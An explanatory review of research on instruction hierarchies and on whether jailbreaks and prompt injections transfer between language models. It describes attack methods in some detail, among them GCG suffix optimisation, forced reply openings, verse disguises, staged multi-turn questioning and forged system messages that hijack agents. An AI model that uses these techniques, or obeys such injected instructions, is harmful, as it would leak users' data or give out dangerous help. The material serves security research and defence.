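# How Language Models Differ under Conflicting Instructions, and Whether Adversarial Prompts Transfer between Them

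## Conflicting instructions, adversarial prompts and what transfer means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and email assistants on such models, which usually receive instructions from more than one party. The company writes some, the user types others, and a web page or email that the model opens may contain a few more. These instructions are usually compatible, but sometimes they conflict. Suppose a developer tells the model to answer only in JSON, a rigid data format that other software can parse, and a user then asks for ordinary prose. The model can't follow both instructions, so it has to favor one over the other.

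*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this conflict and 40 others like it, such as bulleted against numbered lists and past tense against present. Given only one of the two instructions, every model followed it in at least 94% of trials. Given both, models followed the developer's instruction in 10% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. So all the models can write JSON, but they differ in whose instruction they follow when two conflict. Attackers exploit such conflicts with prompts designed to make a model follow the wrong instruction, and researchers disagree on whether a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

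### How instructions reach a model, and how they should rank

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, distinguish four kinds of text in a conversation. System messages contain the developer's rules and a list of the tools the model may use. User messages contain what the user types. The other two are the model's earlier replies and the outputs of tools, such as search results or the body of an email.

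The network receives these as a single input. Software labels each message with its role. A chat template, a formatting script that comes with the model, then joins the messages into one string, with special markers to show where each begins and whose it is. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), which the network processes as one sequence. The template usually adds a last marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many openly available models.

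This means that only a few marker tokens separate a developer's instructions from a user's, and how much those markers affect the model depends on its training. Some templates barely mark the difference. The template for Google's Gemma-3-27B has no system role and puts the developer's text in the user's message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that labelling an instruction "system" made practically no difference to that model. In *IHEval*, a benchmark of instruction conflicts, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note other models that either had no system messages or did not distinguish them from user messages.

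Wallace and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed the instruction hierarchy as a rule for settling conflicts between instructions. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs. They compare the situation without such a rule to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. Under the hierarchy, a model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is "aligned" with the higher ones. For example, a car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a customer asks. If an instruction is "misaligned", such as a customer's order to sell a car for one dollar, the model should ignore it where possible and refuse if there is no other way to proceed. Wallace and colleagues also count off-topic requests as misaligned, such as asking the car-sales bot about fluid dynamics, so their category is broader than instruction conflicts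 proper, in which the model cannot obey both sides. In the opening example, the model should clearly use JSON under the hierarchy.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, has since extended the ranking. It puts a "root" level of fixed rules at the top, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then defaults that context can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority of their own. In this document "system" means OpenAI's own rules, and developers rank one level lower, whereas benchmarks such as *IHEval* keep the older usage, in which the system message belongs to the developer. Both versions of the hierarchy prescribe how models should behave, and OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

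### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The two main kinds of attack on language models differ in who attacks whom. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in something the model will read, and the victim is usually the user. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an email assistant for the latest message. The message contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant does so. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite a real exploit, EchoLeak, in which a malicious email overrode a system's instructions and extracted confidential files without the victim clicking anything. Wallace and colleagues call this kind of injection indirect, and use "direct injection" for cases where the application's own user supplies the hostile instruction, for instance to misuse a translation service.

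In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as submitting a modified version, P′, of a request P that the developer has trained the model to refuse. The jailbreak succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P.

Injection is plainly an instruction conflict, since the email's instructions differ from the user's. A jailbreak is less obviously one, because the system message may not mention weapons at all, and Wallace and colleagues concede that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. Wei and colleagues explain the conflict in terms of what they call competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These objectives usually coexist, but a jailbreak sets them against each other. One method adds a harmless-looking demand about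 how the reply should begin. Training in instruction following favours meeting the demand, and once the reply has opened in an obliging tone, a refusal becomes an improbable continuation. When Wei and colleagues changed the demanded opening to a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful content. Another method rules out the usual wording of refusals, and it lost all its effect when they inverted the rules. These checks show that the attacks depended on the content of the added instructions, and not merely on the length or strangeness of the prompt.

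On this account, a jailbreak is a conflict between two instructions, one of which does not appear in the prompt because the developer trained it into the model. The *Model Spec* states that instruction explicitly. It places prohibitions on serious harm at the root level, so they outrank a user's request for help with a bomb. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a test suite from the security company HiddenLayer, likewise treats both kinds of attack as failures of the hierarchy if the resulting behaviour conflicts with a higher-priority instruction.

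Experiments give some support for grouping the two together, though it's weaker than it looks. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the hierarchy with no jailbreaks in the training data, and its robustness to jailbreaks still improved by over 30%. But that test put the jailbreak text in the system message, the highest-ranked position, so a model that applied the ranking literally should have obeyed it. The trained model also did worse on harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks. A general tendency to refuse jailbreak-like text would explain both results at least as well as a learned ranking of instructions.

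Some jailbreaks involve no rival instruction. Wei and colleagues describe a second failure, mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model may learn to answer questions written in a standard computer encoding that looks like gibberish to people, without any training examples of refusing such questions. Its safety rule then has no effect on them.

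Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried on the leading models of early 2023, but this doesn't prove that the principles correctly explain why the attacks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for such failures are still insufficiently understood. Newer research, including *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), still uses the hypothesis as a working assumption.

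### Transfer between models, universality across requests

Researchers typically develop an adversarial prompt on one model, the source model, and then try it on another, the target model. If it works there, it has transferred. The prompt may be readable prose, such as a role-playing scenario, or an adversarial suffix, a string that usually means nothing to people. A program finds the suffix by optimization and appends it to the request. Transfer matters because an attacker can experiment without limit on a downloadable model and then needs only a few attempts on a commercial product.

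Universality is different from transfer. A universal prompt uses a fixed wrapper that works for many harmful requests placed inside it. Wei and colleagues observe that attackers can build such "input-agnostic" jailbreaks. Suppose someone tunes a wrapper on a Llama model using one harmful request. The wrapper is universal if it also gets answers to a hundred other requests on that model, and it has transferred if it gets an answer to the original request on a Qwen model. Neither property implies the other. A wrapper that exploits some quirk of Llama's training could work for every request on Llama and none on Qwen, while a clever pretext for one particular question might work on a dozen models but be useless for any other question. If an experiment changes the request and the model at the same time, a low score doesn't show which property the prompt lacks.

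A fair test of transfer also needs a target model that would refuse the bare request, since otherwise its answer can't be attributed to the adversarial prompt. For their larger test set, Wei and colleagues kept only the 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer when asked directly. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so a stricter standard would have produced lower success rates from the same replies.

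It also matters whether the exact wording of a prompt transfers or the method behind it. Two models might both be vulnerable to disguised requests, but to different disguises. A prompt that works on one would then fail on the other, even though they share the weakness.

### What "architecture-specific" usually means

A prompt may work on Llama and fail on Qwen for reasons other than architecture. Strictly, architecture is the structure of the network, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and how information passes between tokens. Many papers use the word more broadly to mean the model family, or the models from one developer's line. Families can differ in network structure, but also in many other ways that could make a prompt fail. Their tokenizers may split the same string into different pieces, which should matter most for a suffix that a program optimized token by token.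 Their templates mark roles differently, and some leave certain roles unmarked. Their training data determine which languages and encodings a model can understand, and so which disguises an attacker can use. Their safety training covers different requests and tricks.

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two models from the Hugging Face guide, started from the same base model and so share a network structure, but they use different role markers and went through different chat training. A prompt that worked on one and failed on the other would not be architecture-specific in the strict sense. Models within a family can also differ. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and found that the system label had a real effect on the two larger models and almost none on the smallest.

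In one respect, architecture is a better argument for shared weaknesses than for separate ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that modern network designs treat all input alike, whether it comes from the system message, the user or a document, and that neither markers nor training fixes this at the level of the architecture. If they are right, nearly every model family has this flaw, and the differences between families would have to come mostly from what developers do on top of the architecture.

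### Where the two views part

Views differ on how much adversarial prompts transfer between models, and when. One view is that models share weaknesses because developers train similar networks on overlapping text and then ask them to be both helpful and safe. A prompt that sets these aims against each other in one model should therefore do so in another. The other view is that each model has its own weaknesses, which come from its template, its data and the attacks its developer trained against, so success on one model is a poor guide to success on another. Both views can be partly right, since models may share some weaknesses and not others.

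Model families differ widely in how they resolve ordinary conflicts. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations and found that compliance with the higher-ranked instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, which fits the second view better. The conflicts in their benchmark involve reply format, disclosure of information and tool use, among other things. But a wide spread in compliance rates doesn't by itself show that the models are vulnerable to different attacks, since one model may give way more often than another and still give way to the same prompts. The cause of the differences also matters, because a gap that comes from missing role markers may close with the next release, whereas one rooted in the network's structure would last longer.

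The views also make different predictions about transfer. If models share weaknesses, transfer should depend on what the source and target models have in common, such as similar internal representations, or on the strength of the prompt. If they don't, prompts should rarely transfer outside a model family, and it should be hard to predict when they will. The direction of transfer is also disputed. A prompt that works against a strong, heavily trained model might work against weaker ones almost automatically, or it might depend on abilities that the weaker ones lack.

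An attacker model, a language model trained or prompted to write adversarial prompts, can produce a new prompt for each target. With this kind of automated search, a defender may gain little when any one prompt fails to transfer, and it may matter more whether the search procedure works as well on the next model as it did on the last.

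## The view that models share their weaknesses

If models are alike in their data, design and training, a prompt that exploits one should often exploit others. People who hold this view treat a prompt's success on one model as evidence that it will work on another, even if the other model comes from a different company and the attacker has never examined it. They don't expect every prompt to work on every model.

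The idea comes from work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Other networks often misclassified the altered pictures too, even if they had a different number of layers or had learned from different examples, though the rates ran from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found the same effect in programs that are not neural networks. They also got classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to mislabel 96% and 89% of altered inputs, using a substitute model trained on the services' answers to 800 queries. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are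 Features*, proposed that pictures contain faint patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the right label. On this account, any classifier trained for accuracy will tend to learn these patterns, so an attacker who alters them fools every classifier that relies on them. To test this, the researchers trained five network designs on pictures whose only useful information was such patterns, taken from an attack on one original network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

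There was some reason to doubt that this would carry over to chatbots. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), cites a 2017 finding that attacks on image classifiers transfer easily between models when any wrong label will do, but attacks meant to produce one particular wrong label rarely produce it on another model. A jailbreak looks more like the second kind, since the attacker wants an answer to a specific question, not gibberish. But the survey adds that the distinction disappears when a classifier has only two possible outputs, and a chatbot's choice between refusing and complying is close to that case.

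### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the precedent to chatbots with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens to a harmful request and changes those tokens until the model answers the request.

To do this, the program needs a measure of how close a suffix is to working. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model's reply opens by agreeing to the request. As Wei and colleagues had argued, such an opening makes a refusal unlikely. The chosen opening also restates the request, because otherwise the search might find a suffix that merely changes the subject to something harmless. If r is the request, s the suffix and y the desired opening, the program tries to minimize the loss

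L(s) = −log p(y | r, s)

where p(y | r, s) is the probability of the whole opening, or the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A lower loss means a more probable opening.

Minimizing the loss is hard because tokens are discrete, so they can only be swapped, not adjusted slightly like the brightness of a pixel. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so trying every swap at all 20 positions would take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model for a single improvement. GCG instead uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would lower the loss. This takes little compute, but the estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and a swap is a large one. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It then samples some swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model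 on each to find the true loss, keeps the best one, and repeats the process.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost identically to GCG, but at each step it picked one position in advance and considered swaps only there. This restriction made it much less effective. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open model Vicuna-7B produce specific harmful strings word for word, GCG succeeded on 88% of them and AutoPrompt on 25%.

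So far this gives a suffix for one request on one model. To make it universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over 25 requests, bringing in each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A suffix built this way on Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of 100 new requests to the same model, and one built on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%. To make the suffix transferable, they also added up the losses over several models, because a suffix that has to work on all of them can't depend too heavily on the quirks of any one.

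GCG requires access to a model's internal weights, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could run it directly on ChatGPT or Claude. Zou and colleagues built their suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model. For one suffix, they also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then tried the suffixes on the commercial models of the time with 388 new requests. The table gives the share of requests each model answered.

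| Target model | Request alone | With one suffix (Vicuna and Guanaco) | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked, so its figures are well above what a single prompt achieved. The PaLM-2 figures use an even looser standard, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies for each prompt and counted a success if any complied. But even the lower figures were surprising in 2023, because mostly meaningless strings optimized on small open models worked on a third or more of requests to commercial systems from three companies.

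Zou and colleagues argued that the commercial models probably differ a good deal in design and training, so the suffixes' success on them suggests that some transfer is to be expected among "language models trained on any similar sources". But they acknowledged that Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. This makes Vicuna a partial copy of GPT-3.5, the model on which the suffixes worked best. Researchers on image classifiers already knew that attacks transfer much better between a model and its copies than between independent models. The 86.6% success rate on GPT-3.5 may therefore be due mainly to its resemblance to Vicuna. The suffixes worked for about 2% of requests to Claude 2, which is less closely related to Vicuna, though a content filter in Claude's chat interface may have blocked some of the attempts.

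The suffixes transferred better and better through the first half of the optimization and then got worse, even though the loss on the source models did not rise. The search may first find weaknesses that many models have and later begin to fit peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco. Joining three suffixes into one long one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

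Later attempts to reproduce this kind of suffix transfer have often failed, but the view still has prominent defenders. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) write that recent findings "conclusively show that jailbreaks often transfer between models" despite different architectures and training data. One of them, Zico Kolter, also worked on GCG. The paper's own experiments gave more mixed results. For each of four small open models, the team built 100 suffixes for every request in a standard set, or 10,000 per model. Some suffixes worked on many requests, some on hardly any, and some failed on the request they were built for but succeeded on others. Suffixes transferred between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, but much better in one direction than the other.

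### Why ordinary language should travel better

GCG is a hard test of the view that models share their weaknesses, because the token strings it produces may depend on a particular model's tokenizer. A prompt in ordinary language works through its meaning, which every capable model has to understand. If models share a weakness for a certain kind of request, a readable version of that request should work on all of them.

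*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reviews several jailbreak methods. Role play puts the request inside a fiction, which makes it unclear whether the model's rules about refusing still apply. Persuasion, such as appeals to urgency, sympathy or impressive-looking data, can work because models have learned how people influence one another. Both methods exploit what models learn from human writing, the part of their training they have most in common.

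Staged conversation spreads the attack over several messages. Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Context Through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*, had a second language model write a few questions that were each harmless but led step by step towards the harmful one. The target answered them in turn, so much of the conversation was in its own words by the time the last question arrived. These answers seem to matter a great deal, since in preliminary tests the attack failed when all the questions were sent together without answers but worked when the answers were included. They may also help the method transfer, because each new target writes its own. Cheng and colleagues report that questions written for one model had a high success rate on others, and they call the poor transfer of automatically generated prompts "a major bottleneck" of earlier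 methods.

They also compared success rates across models by attacking each one directly with 50 harmful requests. Their method succeeded on 86% of requests to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 12% of those to Claude 2. PAIR and TAP, two rival methods that also produce readable prompts, succeeded on 60% to 80% of requests to the GPT models and 6% to 8% of those to Claude 2. Claude 2 resisted all three methods, as it had resisted the GCG suffixes. This suggests that it is harder to break in general, more than that it has weaknesses of its own, so the result is consistent with the view that models share their weaknesses.

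The GCG results themselves give some support to the idea that meaning matters. A few of the suffixes contained readable fragments that roughly described the goal of the optimization, and Zou and colleagues had the impression that this happened more often when they optimized over several requests and models at once. But readability is also a disadvantage for the attacker, because developers can read, collect and train against a role-playing prompt that every model can understand. Zou and colleagues also point out that developers concentrate their safety training on the kinds of attack that people write by hand.

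### Poems against 25 models

Bisconti and colleagues tested one readable disguise, poetry, on 25 models from nine providers, an unusually wide range. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each of which expressed a harmful request through metaphor. They sent each poem to each model once, in a single message under the provider's default settings, without adapting it to the model. There was no source model, so the experiment measured a common weakness directly rather than transfer in the strict sense.

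Three of the 25 models under test also judged the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample. A reply counted as unsafe if it contained usable help or merely went along with the harmful request. By this standard, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Two of the poems, both about computer crime, each got unsafe replies from 21 of the 25 models without any change in the poem's wording between models. The least successful poem got unsafe replies from six. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to every poem, and GPT-5 nano gave none.

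Twenty poems by practised writers might not be representative, so Bisconti and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark as verse, using one fixed set of instructions. Models gave unsafe replies to the prose requests 8% of the time and to the verse ones 43% of the time, so most of the successes can't be explained by models that would have answered the prose versions anyway.

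| Provider | Prose requests | Same requests in verse | Hand-written poems (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 85–95% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 80–95% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 75–100% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 70–90% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 75% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 35–45% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 0–65% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 10–45% |

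Verse raised the rate of unsafe replies for every provider, as one would expect if models share their weaknesses. But the increase was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek and only 3 for Anthropic, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.3% to 0.6%. A DeepSeek model had written the verse, but that can't be the main reason DeepSeek's models did badly, because they did just as badly on the hand-written poems.

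Bisconti and colleagues conclude that the weakness is "structural rather than provider-specific". They also report that a model's provider predicted its vulnerability better than its size or capability did, which seems to conflict with that conclusion. Both findings could be true if nearly all models start out with the weakness and some developers have since trained most of it away. In that case, "structural" is too strong, because training can reduce the weakness. A weakness could also be common to most models one year and limited to a few the next.

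The study also does not establish which feature of the poems is responsible, which could be metaphor, rhythm or narrative framing. A follow-up on Portuguese verse, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), notes that the original was a preprint without peer review, and connects its result to the idea from Wei and colleagues that safety training does not extend to unfamiliar styles of text. The smaller GPT-5 models resisted the converted poems better than the largest one. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to find the request inside the metaphor. If so, only models that can understand such prompts share the weakness.

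### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

AI agents are models that act through tools such as a calendar or a database. The broadest evidence from 2025 on prompt injection and other attacks against them comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers and appeared in 44 scenarios. In one, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. In another, the attacker planted text in an event listing so that a calendar assistant would delete all the user's appointments. The organizers did not tell participants which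 model they were attacking.

The organizers then replayed attacks that had succeeded on one model against each of the others. Attacks worked best on the models participants had developed them for, and pairs of models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. But attacks also transferred widely to other models, which the organizers read as a sign of shared vulnerabilities. They warn that different AI systems could fail together.

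They also assembled a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks, with up to five for each combination of model and target behaviour (the specific violation sought in a scenario). They tried it on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly all behaviours for most models. The benchmark included attacks developed on the competition models themselves, so the results for models outside the competition are better evidence of transfer. Even for those models, only one of the ten attempts had to work, and all were drawn from a collection of proven attacks. The result shows that defenders should worry about a large stock of old attacks, but not that a typical attack transfers.

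To find out how many attacks were universal, the organizers grouped them by wording. They used a language model to turn each successful single-message attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then compared each attack with its 100 nearest neighbours and linked two attacks if their similarity was above 0.9 (where 1 means identical) and they aimed at different behaviours. Each set of linked attacks formed a cluster, usually from a common template that participants had filled in with different goals. The clusters they present as universal covered at least five behaviours and at least two models.

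The organizers call the universal attacks "a significant subset" but give no percentage. In the same sentence they say that most attacks were "highly tailored to particular behavior–model pairs", even though their paper stresses how well attacks transfer. The clusters are also weaker evidence than they may appear. The threshold of two models is low, since both could come from one developer. The attacks in a cluster are near-copies of one another, and each had to succeed on only one model, so a cluster that covers eight models need not contain any single text that worked on all eight. Participants also had a reason to reuse their templates, because part of the prize money went to those with the largest number of successful breaks.

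The best evidence for universality is a single template that the organizers examined more closely. It worked on models from three companies, though best on Google's. It succeeded on 58%, 50% and 45% of behaviours with three Gemini models, and on 33% with each of Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The models have much more in common in the methods that work against them. One of the most frequent strategies was to write text that imitates a new system message and either adds exceptions to the old rules or replaces them entirely. Versions of it succeeded on every model and every behaviour. This fits Wu and colleagues' argument that current networks treat all input alike. Attackers may have to reword the forged message for each model, but all the models can treat it as real.

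### What the view predicts

If models share their weaknesses, adversarial prompts should transfer better between models that have more in common, for instance because one learned from the other's outputs. Prompts that work through their meaning should transfer better than meaningless strings of tokens. Old attacks should work on new models that nobody has yet attacked, as they did on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

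The view makes a more precise prediction about which prompts succeed. Suppose that 5% of a set of prompts break model A and 70% break model B. If both models have the same weaknesses and A is only better defended, nearly all the prompts that break A should also break B. If each has its own weaknesses, the prompts that break A should break B no more often than the rest of the set does. Both cases are compatible with average success rates of 5% and 70%, so researchers need to compare the models prompt by prompt. They also need to use prompts of similar strength, because a very strong prompt might break two models for different reasons.

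Low transfer to a single well-defended model such as Claude 2 is therefore only weak evidence against the view. Stronger evidence would be two models that are about equally easy to break but fail on different prompts, especially if the prompts were readable and both models plainly understood them. The view would also be seriously weakened if transfer largely disappeared whenever the source model had not learned from the target's outputs. The GCG results of 2023 would then mostly reflect Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs and be weak evidence about language models in general.

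## The view that each model has its own weak points

The opposing view is based on how people make adversarial prompts. Someone who tunes a prompt on a Llama model keeps whatever gets that model to comply, and nothing in the process favours weaknesses that a Qwen or Claude model also has. The finished prompt may depend on Llama's own tokenizer, chat template or safety training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to work on a model that differs in these. Safety training may also make models' weaknesses diverge over time, because each developer trains against the attacks it knows about.

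This view can plausibly explain the transfer that researchers reported in 2023. Some models refuse plainly harmful requests but have had so little safety training that many kinds of odd input will overcome the refusal. If a suffix developed on another model overcomes it, that may show only that the target was fragile. Prompts could then transfer often to weakly trained models and rarely between well-trained ones.

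### Suffixes on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models from 2023 and early 2024. ("Triggers" is their name for adversarial suffixes.) They sorted the models by safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate example conversations, some with refusals. In preference optimization, they use comparisons between better and worse replies to make the better kind more likely. Six models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimization for safety. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had not.

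Meade and colleagues used GCG to build new suffixes on the same sets of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. They measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered harmfully. They had built the suffixes on the same 25 requests, so a failure on another model was a failure to transfer between models, not a failure to generalize to new requests.

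On average, the suffixes did not transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one of the Starling models. They did transfer from some of the source sets to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, neither of which had gone through preference optimization. But they sometimes failed on OpenChat-3.5, which hadn't either, so the type of training doesn't fully explain the differences. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 that Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The 2023 results therefore depended heavily on the choice of target models.

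The best evidence that some refusals are fragile comes from a model that Meade and colleagues made by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. In ordinary safety tests, their model was almost as safe as the Chat model, with harmful replies to 0.2% of requests on average against 0%. Yet GCG broke their model within the first few steps of optimization, while the Chat model was very hard to break. The two models have the same network structure and tokenizer and refuse the same sorts of request, so the difference must come from how they learned to refuse.

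This is good evidence that weak training makes a model easy to attack, but weaker evidence that well-trained models have different weaknesses. GCG barely worked on the well-trained models even when run on them directly. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat added only four percentage points on that model. A suffix that hardly works on its source model can't show whether the source and target share a weakness.

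The same problem affects one of the study's most striking results, that suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Zou and colleagues had found that suffixes built on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used a different search that succeeded on both sizes of Llama 2, and its suffixes transferred between them to some extent. Meade and colleagues may therefore have seen no transfer partly because their searches didn't find good suffixes. They acknowledge that many of their searches on preference-optimized models had found nothing that worked after 24 hours, and they don't claim that transferable suffixes don't exist. The journal version of their study, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025),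 has a more neutral title, and its abstract changes the description of the suffixes from "not universal" to "not consistently transferable".

### The right attack for each model

Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted their attack to each model, but not to each request. They succeeded on all 50 of their harmful requests for every leading model they tried, including models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the top score of ten.

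Different attacks worked on different models. For the Llama models, the search had to start from suffixes that had already worked on easier requests. Most of the Claude models were vulnerable to an attack that used an option in Anthropic's interface to supply the opening words of the model's reply. R2D2, which its developers had trained to withstand GCG, was especially vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of the unwanted behaviour. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that "no single method can generalize across all target models".

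R2D2 illustrates how safety training could give a model its own weak points, since training against one attack left it open to another. The Claude result is less relevant, because the weakness lay in the interface. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an open model can supply the start of its reply in the same way. Their study also contains some evidence of shared weaknesses. Their main prompt template, tuned on GPT-3.5 Turbo, was a good starting point for other models. A prompt carried over from GPT-4 Turbo worked on Claude 3 Sonnet for all 50 requests.

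In *Jailbreaking? One Step Is Enough!*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran several existing attacks on seven models with 120 harmful questions. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase and a trained classifier labelled it harmful. GCG succeeded on 51% of questions with Qwen-2-7B and 17% with Llama-3.1-8B. GPTFuzzer, which uses a language model to vary jailbreak templates written by people, succeeded on 12.5% with Qwen-2 and 67.5% with Llama 3.1. Neither model resisted both methods better than the other, which suggests that they have different weak points.

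Zheng and colleagues then tried the prompts that had succeeded on Vicuna-13B on the other models. The table compares some of these results with the same methods' success rates when they ran directly on the target model. DRA is another method that produces readable prompts, by disguising the request.

| Method | Target | Prompts carried over from Vicuna | Method run directly on target |
|---|---|---|---|
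| GPTFuzzer | GLM-4-9B | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| GPTFuzzer | Qwen-2-7B | 85.5% | 12.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.4% | 67.5% |
| DRA | GLM-4-9B | 85.6% | 94.2% |
| DRA | Qwen-2-7B | 73.1% | 0% |
| DRA | GPT-3.5 | 16.4% | 93.3% |

Some of these figures fit the view very well. GPTFuzzer could break Llama 3.1 on most questions, but the exact prompts it had found on Vicuna mostly failed on Llama. DRA showed the same pattern on GPT-3.5.

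The Qwen-2 figures are hard to believe. DRA failed on every question when it ran on Qwen-2 directly, yet 73% of its prompts from Vicuna succeeded there. A method that can adapt its prompts to a model should do at least as well as prompts made for a different model. The carried-over prompts had all worked on Vicuna, but that selection can't explain such a large gap, because the methods broke Vicuna on about 90% of questions. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how they counted a success. This also casts doubt on the reversal between GCG and GPTFuzzer, which depends on GPTFuzzer's 12.5% success rate on Qwen-2. If the real rate were closer to 85%, Qwen-2 would be the easier model to break with either method.

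Zheng and colleagues also report that their own method's prompts transferred from Vicuna to the other models 96% of the time on average. If this is right, Llama 3.1, Qwen-2, GPT-3.5 and the rest had at least one weakness in common, and GPTFuzzer's 14% on Llama 3.1 reflects a limitation of its prompts more than a difference between the models. The figure calls for caution because it comes from the method's inventors, who cut part of each reply before judging it and tested no Claude model. Still, the high transfer rate isn't an isolated result, since the method also succeeded on 84% to 99% of questions when they ran it directly on the same targets with one query each.

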